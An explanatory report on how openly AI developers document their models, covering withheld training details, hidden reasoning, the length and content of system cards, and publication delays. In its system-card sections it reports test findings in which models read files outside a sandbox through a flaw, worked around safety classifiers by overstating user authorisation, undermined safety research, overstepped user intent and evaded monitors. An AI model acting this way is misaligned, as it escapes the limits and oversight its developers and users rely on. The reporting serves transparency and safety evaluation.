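A comparison that starts in January 2023 includes the reductions in disclosure at both OpenAI and Google, while one that starts in April includes only Google's. By October, both companies had stopped disclosing the size of their flagship models. Neither company withdrew the cost of its models, because neither had published it before.

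### Anthropic, Meta and the others

Counting only the facts a company has stopped publishing makes Anthropic look steady, because it never published many of them. In Stanford CRFM's item-by-item report on Claude 4, Anthropic gives the same stock answer, that the information is proprietary, for 22 of the 34 indicators about the resources that go into a model. These include the amount of data, computing power, hardware, energy and cost.

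Anthropic describes its training data in general terms. It trained Claude 4 on public internet material up to March 2025, third-party data, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to this use, and data it generated itself. It names Google and Amazon as cloud partners but does not disclose how it divides training between them. Under its 2026 policy on outside reviewers, the company still treats size, architecture and cost as secrets.

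Meta's record is more mixed. In February 2023 it named the datasets behind its first LLaMA model, but for Llama 2 that July it described them only as a new mix of publicly available material. It continued to publish quantities, however, and its July 2024 paper on Llama 3 described a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper also gave the broad mix of subjects in the data.

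Llama 4 followed in April 2025 without a technical report. Stanford HAI treats this as one of the major changes behind Meta's fall in the index. Judged by the eight items alone, though, the loss is smaller than it sounds. The Llama 4 model card still gives the sizes, the amount of data, the type of chip and the chip-hours. It also puts emissions at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published no environmental figures for the flagships that the index team scored. (Meta gives a second figure of zero, because it matches its electricity use with clean energy.)

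The missing report mattered more for understanding Llama 4's training methods. Wan and colleagues name Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in connection with a fall in the number of companies that explain the stages of training and the purpose of each. A researcher could still download the model and count its parameters, but would have much more trouble finding out why it behaves as it does.

Mistral and xAI have become more secretive. Mistral became known for downloadable models, whose size anyone can check. For Medium 3, its closed flagship of 2025, it earned no points on data, computing power or basic facts about the model. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, which showed that the model had 314 billion parameters. For Grok 3 a year later, xAI earned only one point on computing power, for disclosing who supplied it.

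The Chinese developers are more open about these items than most of their American rivals. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish their models' size, architecture and amount of training data. DeepSeek also reported how long it trained R1, the number and type of chips it used, and how it divided computing power among its teams. Only IBM and Writer disclosed more about computing power.

| Item | Claude 4 | Llama 4 | Mistral Medium 3 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) |
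|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training tokens | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data sources | Broad types | Partial | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Computing power | No | Chip-hours | No | No | Chip-hours | No |
| Hardware | No | Chip type | No | Provider only | Chip type and number | Provider only |
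| Energy or carbon | No | 1,999 tonnes of CO₂ | No | No | No | No |
| Cost | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Publishing a model's weights almost automatically discloses the details in the first two rows, but not necessarily those in the third. According to Kili Technology, a company with a commercial interest in training data, Gemma 4 is the first generation of Google's open-weight Gemma family without a published token count, although the sizes of all five models are public. NVIDIA's page for one version lists the amount of data and how Google collected it as undisclosed. The law may lead developers to disclose more, since the EU summary of training content that Google (2026) published for the Gemini 3 Pro family has a field for the size of the data.

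### Training details in the 2025 index

The Transparency Index groups its indicators by topic, and three of the topics cover most of the training details tracked in this section. "Data properties" has five indicators, including the amount of data and its mix of languages and subjects. "Compute" has nine, including chips and water use. "Model information" has four, including size and architecture. The medians below are calculated from the company scores that Wan and colleagues published.

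| Topic | Average | Median | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta | DeepSeek | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Compute | 26% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% | 44% | 100% |
| Model information | 38% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The averages are higher than the typical company's scores. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, and the average would be about 8 per cent without IBM. IBM and Writer scored 100 per cent on compute, while the other 11 companies averaged 12 per cent. OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all three topics.

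Companies averaged 38 per cent for model information, but the five that released their flagship's weights averaged 80 per cent and the other eight averaged 12.5 per cent. All five open-weight developers, and none of the others, earned the point for describing the architecture in detail. An open-weight developer gives up little by describing an architecture that anyone can inspect, so this topic mostly measures how a company releases its models. Scores for data properties are a better sign of willingness to explain, because weights don't reveal those properties. Even Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba earned only one of the five points for data properties, for disclosing the amount of data.

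A developer can disclose some basic facts about a model and still score zero on that indicator, because the point is all or nothing. Anthropic objected and asked the index team to award the point or split the indicator. Its objection is reasonable, but a split would not have changed the ledger's entries for Claude 4's size or architecture.

The index also shows a loss of transparency outside the eight items, as no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has seen the questions can score well without being more capable, as Google showed in 2023. About a hundred extra training steps on selected website extracts raised Gemini Ultra's score on a test of common-sense reasoning to 96 per cent, above the 92.3 per cent that Google measured for GPT-4. OpenAI had published overlap checks for both GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the otherwise guarded GPT-4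 report, it admitted that parts of one set of tests had accidentally been included in the training data. The index may apply a stricter standard than those papers would have met, but none out of 13 is still a poor result for information that companies once routinely disclosed.

### Hidden reasoning text

Many leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Although this text is technically part of a model's output rather than a training detail, it shows what training has taught the model to do, and a rival can use it to train its own model. In early 2023, models that reasoned in steps did so within the answer itself, where users could read all of it.

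When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the full text of the model's reasoning and showed users a summary. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full in January 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Google also showed developers the full text for early versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then replaced it with summaries in May 2025. In the same month, Anthropic began to summarise Claude 4's longest passages of reasoning. It said that this affected about one passage in twenty and that developers who needed the full text could ask for access.

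In 2025, Wan and colleagues added an indicator for reasoning text, one of four on model behaviour. Anthropic earned all four points for Claude 4, so the scorers evidently accepted partial summarising as disclosure. OpenAI has therefore withdrawn nothing on this item, while Google withdrew something it had offered for only a few months.

Users of a model with hidden reasoning can still read the summary and the answer, and developers can see how many reasoning tokens they are paying for. Google also lets developers limit the reasoning. But they can't check the summary against the full reasoning. If the reasoning included cheating on a task as an option and the summary left that out, a customer would have no way to notice.

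### What outsiders can still estimate

Computing power is the easiest of the withheld details to estimate, and two methods are common. The first multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects the model. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the published figure. The second method, which Google used for LaMDA, multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed achieved.

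Both methods need inputs that companies now withhold. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate should count only the parameters that each token passes through. One version of Gemma 4 has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, so an estimate based on the total would be nearly seven times too high. For Gemini 2.5, Google disclosed the size of a pod but not how many pods it used or for how many days. If the possibilities ranged from two pods for 50 days to eight pods for 150 days, the largest estimate would be 12 times the smallest.

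Guesses made with less information can go badly wrong. Soon after GPT-4 came out, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to infer the model's size from the chart with the missing scale. It assumed that an older formula for the effect of scale still held and that errors on code and ordinary language were comparable, and it arrived at about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. Training such a model would have taken more than 1,000 times as much computation as PaLM, or over a million of PaLM's chips running at the same speed for a year. The estimate is almost certainly far too high, but OpenAI's report contains no figure that would correct it.

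Energy is harder to estimate, even for a well-documented model. *Carbontracker* (2020) took OpenAI's published figure for the number of operations used to train GPT-3, assumed that the chips had run at full speed, and estimated that training used about 189 megawatt-hours. A later figure, based on OpenAI's measurements, was nearly seven times higher. Assuming that the chips ran at 56.5 per cent of full speed, as Google's did for LaMDA, would raise the estimate only to 334 megawatt-hours, about a quarter of the later figure. Outsiders knew the type of chip and the number of operations for GPT-3, which they would not know for o3 or Claude 4.

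Estimating a model's carbon emissions also requires knowing the source of its electricity. Training GPT-3 used about three times as much energy as training LaMDA, but its estimated emissions were 21 times as high, mainly because LaMDA's electricity was much cleaner.

The total cost of developing a model includes spending that an estimate of the final training run does not cover. IBM spent $10 million on Granite 3 8B, a fifth of it on the final pre-training run and twice that share on processing data. Writer spent $7 million to $8 million in total, about $6 million of it on computing power. An outsider who estimated Writer's total by multiplying the cost of its final run by five, IBM's ratio, would overstate it several times over. These two small models are also a weak guide to what OpenAI or Google spends on a flagship model.

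Researchers can't work out data sources with comparable arithmetic. They can sometimes get a model to reproduce a memorised passage, which is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. Failing to get the passage doesn't show that it was absent, because models don't memorise most of what they are trained on. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her books therefore still depends on the company or a court for the answer.

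## Comparing system cards by length and content

Developers publish fewer training details than they once did, but their safety documents have become much longer. Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ended on page 317, and its September card for the next version ended on page 212. These page counts do not measure transparency, since a card that is a third shorter is not necessarily a third less transparent.

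A system card's length alone doesn't show whether a developer has become more or less transparent, because extra pages can hold anything from a serious safety finding to a list of blocked websites. It is more useful to check which tests in one card reappear in the next. Between its June and September cards, Anthropic kept its tests of harmful requests, child safety, bias and attacks on AI agents. Most of its specialised alignment tests no longer have their own headings, though some of the results seem to have moved elsewhere.

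### Page and word counts

The table below counts every numbered page of a developer's main document, including the contents list and appendices but excluding separate papers. It shows safety pages separately, because results on coding or mathematics also lengthen a card. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, supplied the figures for all but the two 2026 cards. For those two, the safety pages run from the chapter on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to the end of the alignment chapter, so they exclude model welfare and capabilities.

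| Document | Date | Pages | Safety pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 122 | 75.5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 317 | 202 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 212 | 125 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 31.5 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (Google) | Spring 2025 | 17 | 10 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 14.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 22 | 0 |
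| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 2024 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | No card | – |

These counts start too late to include the GPT-4 system card of March 2023, but they show clear growth since 2025. Even after the cut in September, Anthropic's card had far more safety pages than its Claude 4 card. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has at least 71 pages, more than twice the length of its o3 card. xAI published no card for Grok 3, and Campsie and colleagues call its August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 its first extensive one. However, an earlier card for Grok 4.1 included tests for malicious use in several languages, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), which examines how nine providers document changes to their models.

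Word counts don't depend on page layout. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. The study's companion website lists the GPT-6 Astra card at about 28,000 words. It is the longest OpenAI card in the collection but is shorter than the average system card because Anthropic's long cards raise the average.

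A system card's length can also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, added an appendix on two smaller models on 22 September, and added another on a product called dots a week later. Readers reported that Anthropic's June card had 319 pages when it came out, but the revised version ends on page 317.

Some of the pages have little to do with safety. Anthropic's June card has a seven-page contents list, 56 pages on capabilities and 11 pages of appendices, which are mostly about the model's answers to interview questions on its welfare. A page count also leaves out related documents. In 2025 Google linked its 17-page card to a 45-page paper on tests for stealth and awareness of being tested, and Anthropic published a separate 25-page report on its safeguards for Claude 4.

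Short documents can be more useful than their length suggests. Google released the code for its tests of hacking ability and deceptive behaviour, so outsiders could run them on other models. Meta, whose card differs in length from Google's by less than three pages, wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks but gave no results. DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1 contains no safety evaluations at all, though the company discloses far more than Anthropic about chips and training time.

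### Which tests survive from one card to the next

A better comparison starts with a list of every test in the older card. The reader marks each test as kept or missing in the newer card, then adds the new ones. The reader can also check whether the developer explains why a test is missing and whether it reports the kept tests in as much detail as before.

OpenAI gives such an explanation in the Astra card. The company dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models scored close to the maximum. OpenAI named both tests, so readers can see that it dropped them and can disagree with the decision. It continued with a different set, on which Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23 per cent.

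Anthropic's June and September cards suit this comparison because they cover two versions of one model, three months apart, and have almost the same chapters. The next table covers the cyber, harmlessness and agent chapters and two parts of the alignment chapter. It compares the numbered headings that name a particular test or an outside tester, and counts a renamed heading as kept if its subject is plainly the same.

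| Area | Tests in June | Kept | Missing | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse of agents and prompt injection | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty, diligence and other targeted alignment tests | 15 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Evading safeguards and monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 48 | 26 | 22 | 7 |

The alignment chapter shrank from 119 pages to 49, which accounts for two-thirds of the cut in the card's length. The June card had separate sections on reckless actions, lying about identity, refusing to help with AI safety research, accepting flawed results uncritically, and overconfidence. None of these has its own heading in the September card.

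Anthropic may still run a test and report its results after removing the test's heading. In the September summary, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. Both subjects had their own sections in June. The company seems to have moved them into its automated behavioural audit, a broad set of machine-run tests. If so, readers still get a result, but probably with less explanation of how Anthropic obtained it.

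The risk analysis may also have moved from the system cards to a separate report. The June card has sections on two ways the model could cause a catastrophe, by undermining research at other AI developers or by undermining decisions in major governments. The September card has no such sections. Like the Opus 5.5 card, it refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasoning behind its alignment risk rating.

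The loss of headings for outside testing is harder to explain this way. Four sections of the June card reported work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on the model's hacking ability, its cyber safeguards, its alignment, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. No heading in the September card mentions the institute. The institute's cyber work could be covered under "Additional external testing", but the alignment chapter has no similar section, only one on an incident that an outside tester reported. The evaluation organisation METR tested both models' ability to do AI research.

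Anthropic also covered some topics more narrowly in September than in June. The June card has nine pages on what the model's internal activity revealed about its awareness of misbehaving or being tested, and 11 more on its awareness of being graded. The September card has four pages on the model's internals and three on "verbalized" grader awareness, in which the model writes that it expects a grade. Such awareness is easier to find when it is written down, but Anthropic had reported in June that the model did not always write it down.

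The new sections include one on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, three on how well the cyber safeguards work, and one on whether the model copies answers. New tests can also be kept in later cards. OpenAI first published dedicated tests of behaviour towards users under 18 in an August update to GPT-5.6, and it included tests for that age group again in the Astra card a month later.

Even when a test keeps its name, the scores may not be comparable. Anthropic moved from version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, to version 4.0, and from OSWorld-Verified, a test of general computer use, to OSWorld 2.0. Replacing an easy test makes sense, but the new scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards, because it changes its policies, graders and test data. It reruns some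 tests on older models for comparison, but those models may have changed since release.

According to *Silent Updates*, six of the nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions, but none has a public way to match those results to the exact model a customer is using. Google, for instance, offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version, so a customer who keeps using it may end up with a different model from the one described in the system card they read.

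The September card is shorter, but its summary includes several unfavourable results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. In an outside test, the model used a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic's internal monitoring also found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A company cutting pages to hide embarrassing results would be unlikely to put them in the opening pages.

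### The Simula analysis of the June card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, similarly compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers, led by Michael Riegler, assessed the documentation and did not test the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises their findings. It was published while a US export-control order was keeping both models offline, so outsiders could not have tried them.

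The researchers found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary evaluation methods, and others require very large computing budgets or model settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. Simula found the same practices at other developers.

A system card could spend ten pages on a test's purpose and limitations but leave out the settings needed to repeat it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for clearer reporting of AI tests, distinguishes the information needed to rerun a test from the wider information needed to interpret it, such as its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, similarly argues that a developer's own account of such a system does not verify the developer's claims,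 so the evidence has to be in a form that machines can check and outsiders can score.

Simula also reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the overlap between training data and tests. This would make even a 317-page card less informative, but Simula found that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google.

Models can also find answers online during a test, and Anthropic's later card gives more information about this. Both cards list the web addresses that Anthropic blocked while its models took Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The list grew from 43 entries in June to 73 in September, though only the June appendix explains how the blocking works.

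The most serious charge concerns presentation. Simula points to three areas in which Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models, and argues that Anthropic reported these declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The card's own summary allows a check of each one:

| Decline reported by Simula | Anthropic's summary in the June card |
|---|---|
| About seven times more likely to compromise safety research, in tests by the UK institute | Does not mention it; describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 |
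| Less effective at blocking prompt injection | Describes the results as broadly comparable to two earlier models and highlights a record result on an outside test |
| Worse handling of self-harm risks | Reports "some regressions" and adds that new instructions largely dealt with them |

The charge is strongest for safety research. Anthropic did publish the finding of a sevenfold increase in a model's tendency to work against research into its own behaviour, but the section on the institute's alignment tests starts on page 129, and the launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Both descriptions could be accurate if the behaviour was rare overall. A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent, which would be much more serious. The finding belongs in a summary in either case.

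The charge is weakest for self-harm, because Anthropic reported the decline in the opening pages of the system card. The reassurance that follows is limited, because Anthropic had changed the instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, and a business that runs the model in its own app would not automatically get the new instructions. The company wrote that it was still working on the problem in training.

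The summary also contained a mistake that made the model look worse. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment on later pages. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate to "low", but anyone comparing that rating with the first version of the summary would have seen no change.

Simula also criticises a safeguard that reduced performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This appears to be the original version of Anthropic's protection against people using Fable 5 to build rival frontier models. On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic recorded in the change log that it had changed the safeguard to pass such requests to an Opus model. It rewrote most of the original description, but the log shows that an earlier version existed.

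The researchers regard poor presentation of declines as an industry-wide problem and found comparable cases in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's next card contains another example. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, but put this in a paragraph that starts by saying the model's hacking ability had not reached the highest risk level. The Astra card presents a decline more clearly. One of the seven points at the front begins with the statement that Astra's "monitorability has decreased", followed by an explanation that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try.

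### Scoring the contents

The 2025 Transparency Index is a rougher measure, but it scores every company on the same questions. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60 per cent of the points on risks and 80 per cent on mitigations, the steps a company takes to reduce those risks. Google earned 20 and 40 per cent, and xAI earned zero on both. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on training data and computing power, so the index confirms that they are much more open about safety than about how they build their models.

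These scores are another reason to distrust page counts. OpenAI and Anthropic tied even though the Claude 4 card had nearly three times as many safety pages as the o3 card. The additional pages may contain valuable detail, but a yes-or-no indicator doesn't measure it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a large difference between the two companies' cards. In *GPT-5.6*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "a light read" by his standards and wrote that it lacked many things found in Anthropic's.

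*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents a newer scheme that gives partial credit. It divides documentation into eight sections worth 100 points in total, including 25 for safety tests and 20 for critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. For each item, a search service gathers public documents, then three language models independently label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

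The models lost the most points on safety. The 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points for information on deceptive behaviour, and 124 of 200 for hallucinations, or made-up information. The team also found that inconsistent headings make the documents hard to compare. In its sample of 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, information about a model's use appeared under 97 different headings, so someone searching for the same heading in every card would miss most of it.

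xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. For xAI this is a striking contrast with its 14 points out of 100 in the Transparency Index. Part of the difference may be real progress, because the index team scored Grok 3, which had no card, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1. Most of the rest probably comes from the weights. Architecture, training data, data processing, hardware and energy are worth only 20 points between them, so a company could reveal nothing about any of these and still score 80.

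The Atlas is best used for finding gaps across many models, because its individual scores are less dependable. Mamirov and colleagues describe the safety sections of OpenAI's GPT-5 card as the most extensive of the five frontier cards they reviewed, but they do not list OpenAI among the companies scoring about 80 per cent. Thin documents on its older models might explain this. Three language models can also all make the same mistake, especially if the search misses a document. The paper describes 23 scored items but lists 36, so anyone repeating the work would first have to find out which number is right.

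### How much evidence belongs in a card

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies should publish far more of the evidence behind their safety conclusions. Cotra works on outside investigations at METR and is concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks the science of that risk is too immature for outsiders to simply audit companies' claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. For example, companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to pass the tests.

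In her view, outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves. Evaluators would then have to show that their work was competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Scientists outside the industry could also help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from faster development.

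Cotra also argues that publication helps rival companies learn from one another. Law and custom make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so their researchers read each other's papers, system cards and risk reports. She often hears from researchers who want to know how another company handles monitoring or alignment training, but the documents rarely contain enough practical detail for them to copy the method.

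This standard is more demanding than length. A 20-page section that gives only conclusions could fail to meet it, even if it is much longer than a technical note that passes by including the prompts, settings and raw results. Cotra accepts that some secrecy will remain. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

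There is a reasonable case against putting all this evidence in system cards. A hospital or software company choosing a model needs a few comparable facts on the day of release and may not find them in a book-length document. Campsie and colleagues found the record so hard to use that they tried to fit the most important parts of each release onto a trading card. Mamirov and colleagues propose a common core of 20 to 30 items in a machine-readable format.

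A developer can keep a system card short and publish the detailed evidence separately. Google came close to doing this in one area of safety for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a 17-page card, a separate 45-page paper and public test code. For everything else, Google promised a detailed technical report after the preview period, so customers could start building on the model before they could read the full account.

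## Measuring how late the documents come

The documentation lag, the wait between a model's release and its system card, has not grown steadily since 2023. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card on launch day in March 2023. The best-known delays came in 2025, when OpenAI, Google and xAI each took three to six weeks to publish a card for an important release, and OpenAI decided not to write one for GPT-4.1. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing cards for their flagship models on release day or within about two days. Chinese developers had seldom published any safety results, although that may be starting to change.

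### Starting and stopping the clock

The lag is the time between a product's launch and the publication of its documents, but both dates are open to argument. OpenAI's deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, had a lag of between zero and 23 days, depending on the dates chosen. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to Pro, its most expensive individual plan. A day later OpenAI added a note to the post, rating the underlying model as medium risk. It opened the feature to European Pro users on 5 February and to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 February, the same day it published its *Deep research System Card* (2025).

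| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First Pro users, 2 February | Risk rating in a note, 3 February | 1 day |
| First Pro users, 2 February | System card, 25 February | 23 days |
| European Pro users, 5 February | System card, 25 February | 20 days |
| Plus users, 25 February | System card, 25 February | 0 days |

Developers often call an early release a "preview" or an "experimental" version. If the lag is measured only from general release, a company can shorten it by using one of these labels. It is fairer to measure from the first day any member of the public could use the model, free or paid. Under that rule, the Pro launch counts because anyone in a supported country could subscribe, but a private trial with invited companies does not.

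A limited release exposes fewer people, which partly supports the companies' decision to publish the card later. A card written afterwards can also include what the company learned from the release, but the company could add that in an update and still give early users a card to read.

A reasonable end date is when the first document with safety test results for that particular model is published, with any fuller version recorded as a second date. A one-word risk rating is not enough, because readers cannot see which tests lie behind it. Requiring a complete report would be too strict, since companies revise their cards for months.

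Related models also complicate the measurement. Ask Sage's *Model System Cards* (2026), a list kept by a company that supplies AI models to government customers, treats GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano as properly documented because the main GPT-5 card covers them. For xAI's Grok 4.20, the closest document Ask Sage could find was the card for Grok 4.1, an earlier version. Tests of an earlier model cannot show how its successor behaves, so Grok 4.20 should count as having no card.

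Start dates are usually easy to find. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for example, shows that GPT-5.4 Thinking arrived in ChatGPT on 5 March 2026. Publication dates can be harder to find, because a company may replace the original card with a revised one. The best evidence is a copy of the page saved on launch day.

### The late and missing cards of 2025

OpenAI said it delayed the deep research card because the first release was limited. In its 3 February note, it said it had already run rigorous safety tests and would share the results when it opened the feature to Plus users. It did so, and wrote in the card that it had used the interval for more human and automated testing of certain risks.

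The release was still significant. OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, against 9.1 per cent for its o1 model, though deep research could browse the web and run code during the test. The card rated it medium in all four of OpenAI's risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, acting autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules then allowed a release. Pro users had access to the model for 23 days before OpenAI published the card.

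GPT-4.1 differs from the other cases because OpenAI never meant to write a card for it. OpenAI released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI did already have stronger reasoning models, but it also told customers in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board", which invited them to switch.

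Jurinčić, a researcher whose team at the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, told CyberScoop he expected many businesses to do so. His team needed four to five hours to write instructions that made the model behave securely. A company without security specialists would be more likely to reuse its old instructions and be exposed to any new weaknesses. A card would have been useful to these customers whether or not GPT-4.1 was at the frontier.

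In May 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published a web page of safety test results that included the model. The lag was 30 days from the model's first launch if that page counts as documentation. If only a card counts, the lag had reached 455 days by 13 July 2026, when Ask Sage marked GPT-4.1 as having "no formal card".

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model that anyone could try. It published a short model card 22 days later, on 16 April, and a fuller version 34 days after release, on 28 April. Google said that an experimental release was a way to gather feedback, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The model became generally available on 17 June, so by Google's standard the first card was about two months early.

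In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge it had signed in Seoul the year before. They asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. Both sides could be right about the facts, because they disagreed mainly about which date to measure the delay from.

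xAI's delay was the longest of the three. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card dated 20 August, a lag of 42 days. Grok 4 was xAI's flagship, and the company sold access to it from the first day, so neither OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 nor Google's about experimental releases would have applied. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI itself appears to have given no public reason for holding back the results.

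### Why an average can hide the worst cases

The three late cards had an average lag of 29 days, but that figure leaves out GPT-4.1, which has no card and therefore no publication date to measure. The table below counts GPT-4.1's card as missing and shows how several measures would have changed if xAI had never published its card for Grok 4.

| Measure for the four releases | What happened | If Grok 4's card had never come |
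|---|---|---|
| Average lag of published cards | 29 days | 22.5 days |
| Cards at launch | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Cards within 30 days | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cards missing on 13 July 2026 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average lag, with missing cards counted as late until 13 July 2026 | 135.5 days | 217 days |

On the first measure, the industry would have looked quicker if xAI had published less. The last measure corrects this but grows every day, so researchers who stop counting in different months will get different answers. The most useful figures are probably the shares of models with a card at launch and 30 days later, as long as every release stays in the total.

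These four cases are the ones that drew complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often delays happened. OpenAI documented other releases that year on time. Its GPT-4.5 card (OpenAI, 2025) announces the model's release and is dated 27 February, two days after the deep research card appeared. GPT-4.5 was a "research preview", so OpenAI evidently thought an early or limited release could have a card. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, the day the agent became available. Anthropic also released Claude 4 with its card in May 2025.

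Some developers were already publishing documents on release day in 2023. GPT-4 had one, and Meta released Llama 2 that July with a long paper that included safety tests. Llama 4 had a model card but no technical report, which is a loss of transparency separate from lateness.

### Cards at launch in 2026

For some of the newest models, the lag can be worked out to within a few days. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, and the companion website to the study by Campsie and colleagues dates the model's release to September, so the lag was at most two days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and recorded revisions to their card on 11 June, so that lag was also at most two days.

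| Model | Release | Card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | By 11 June | 0 to 2 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | By mid-July 2026 | By 13 July | Not established |
| Grok 4.20 | By mid-July 2026 | None by 13 July | Missing |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | August | Under a month |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3 September | 0 to 2 days |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | September 2026 | Yes | Not established |
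| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 17 November | 0 days |

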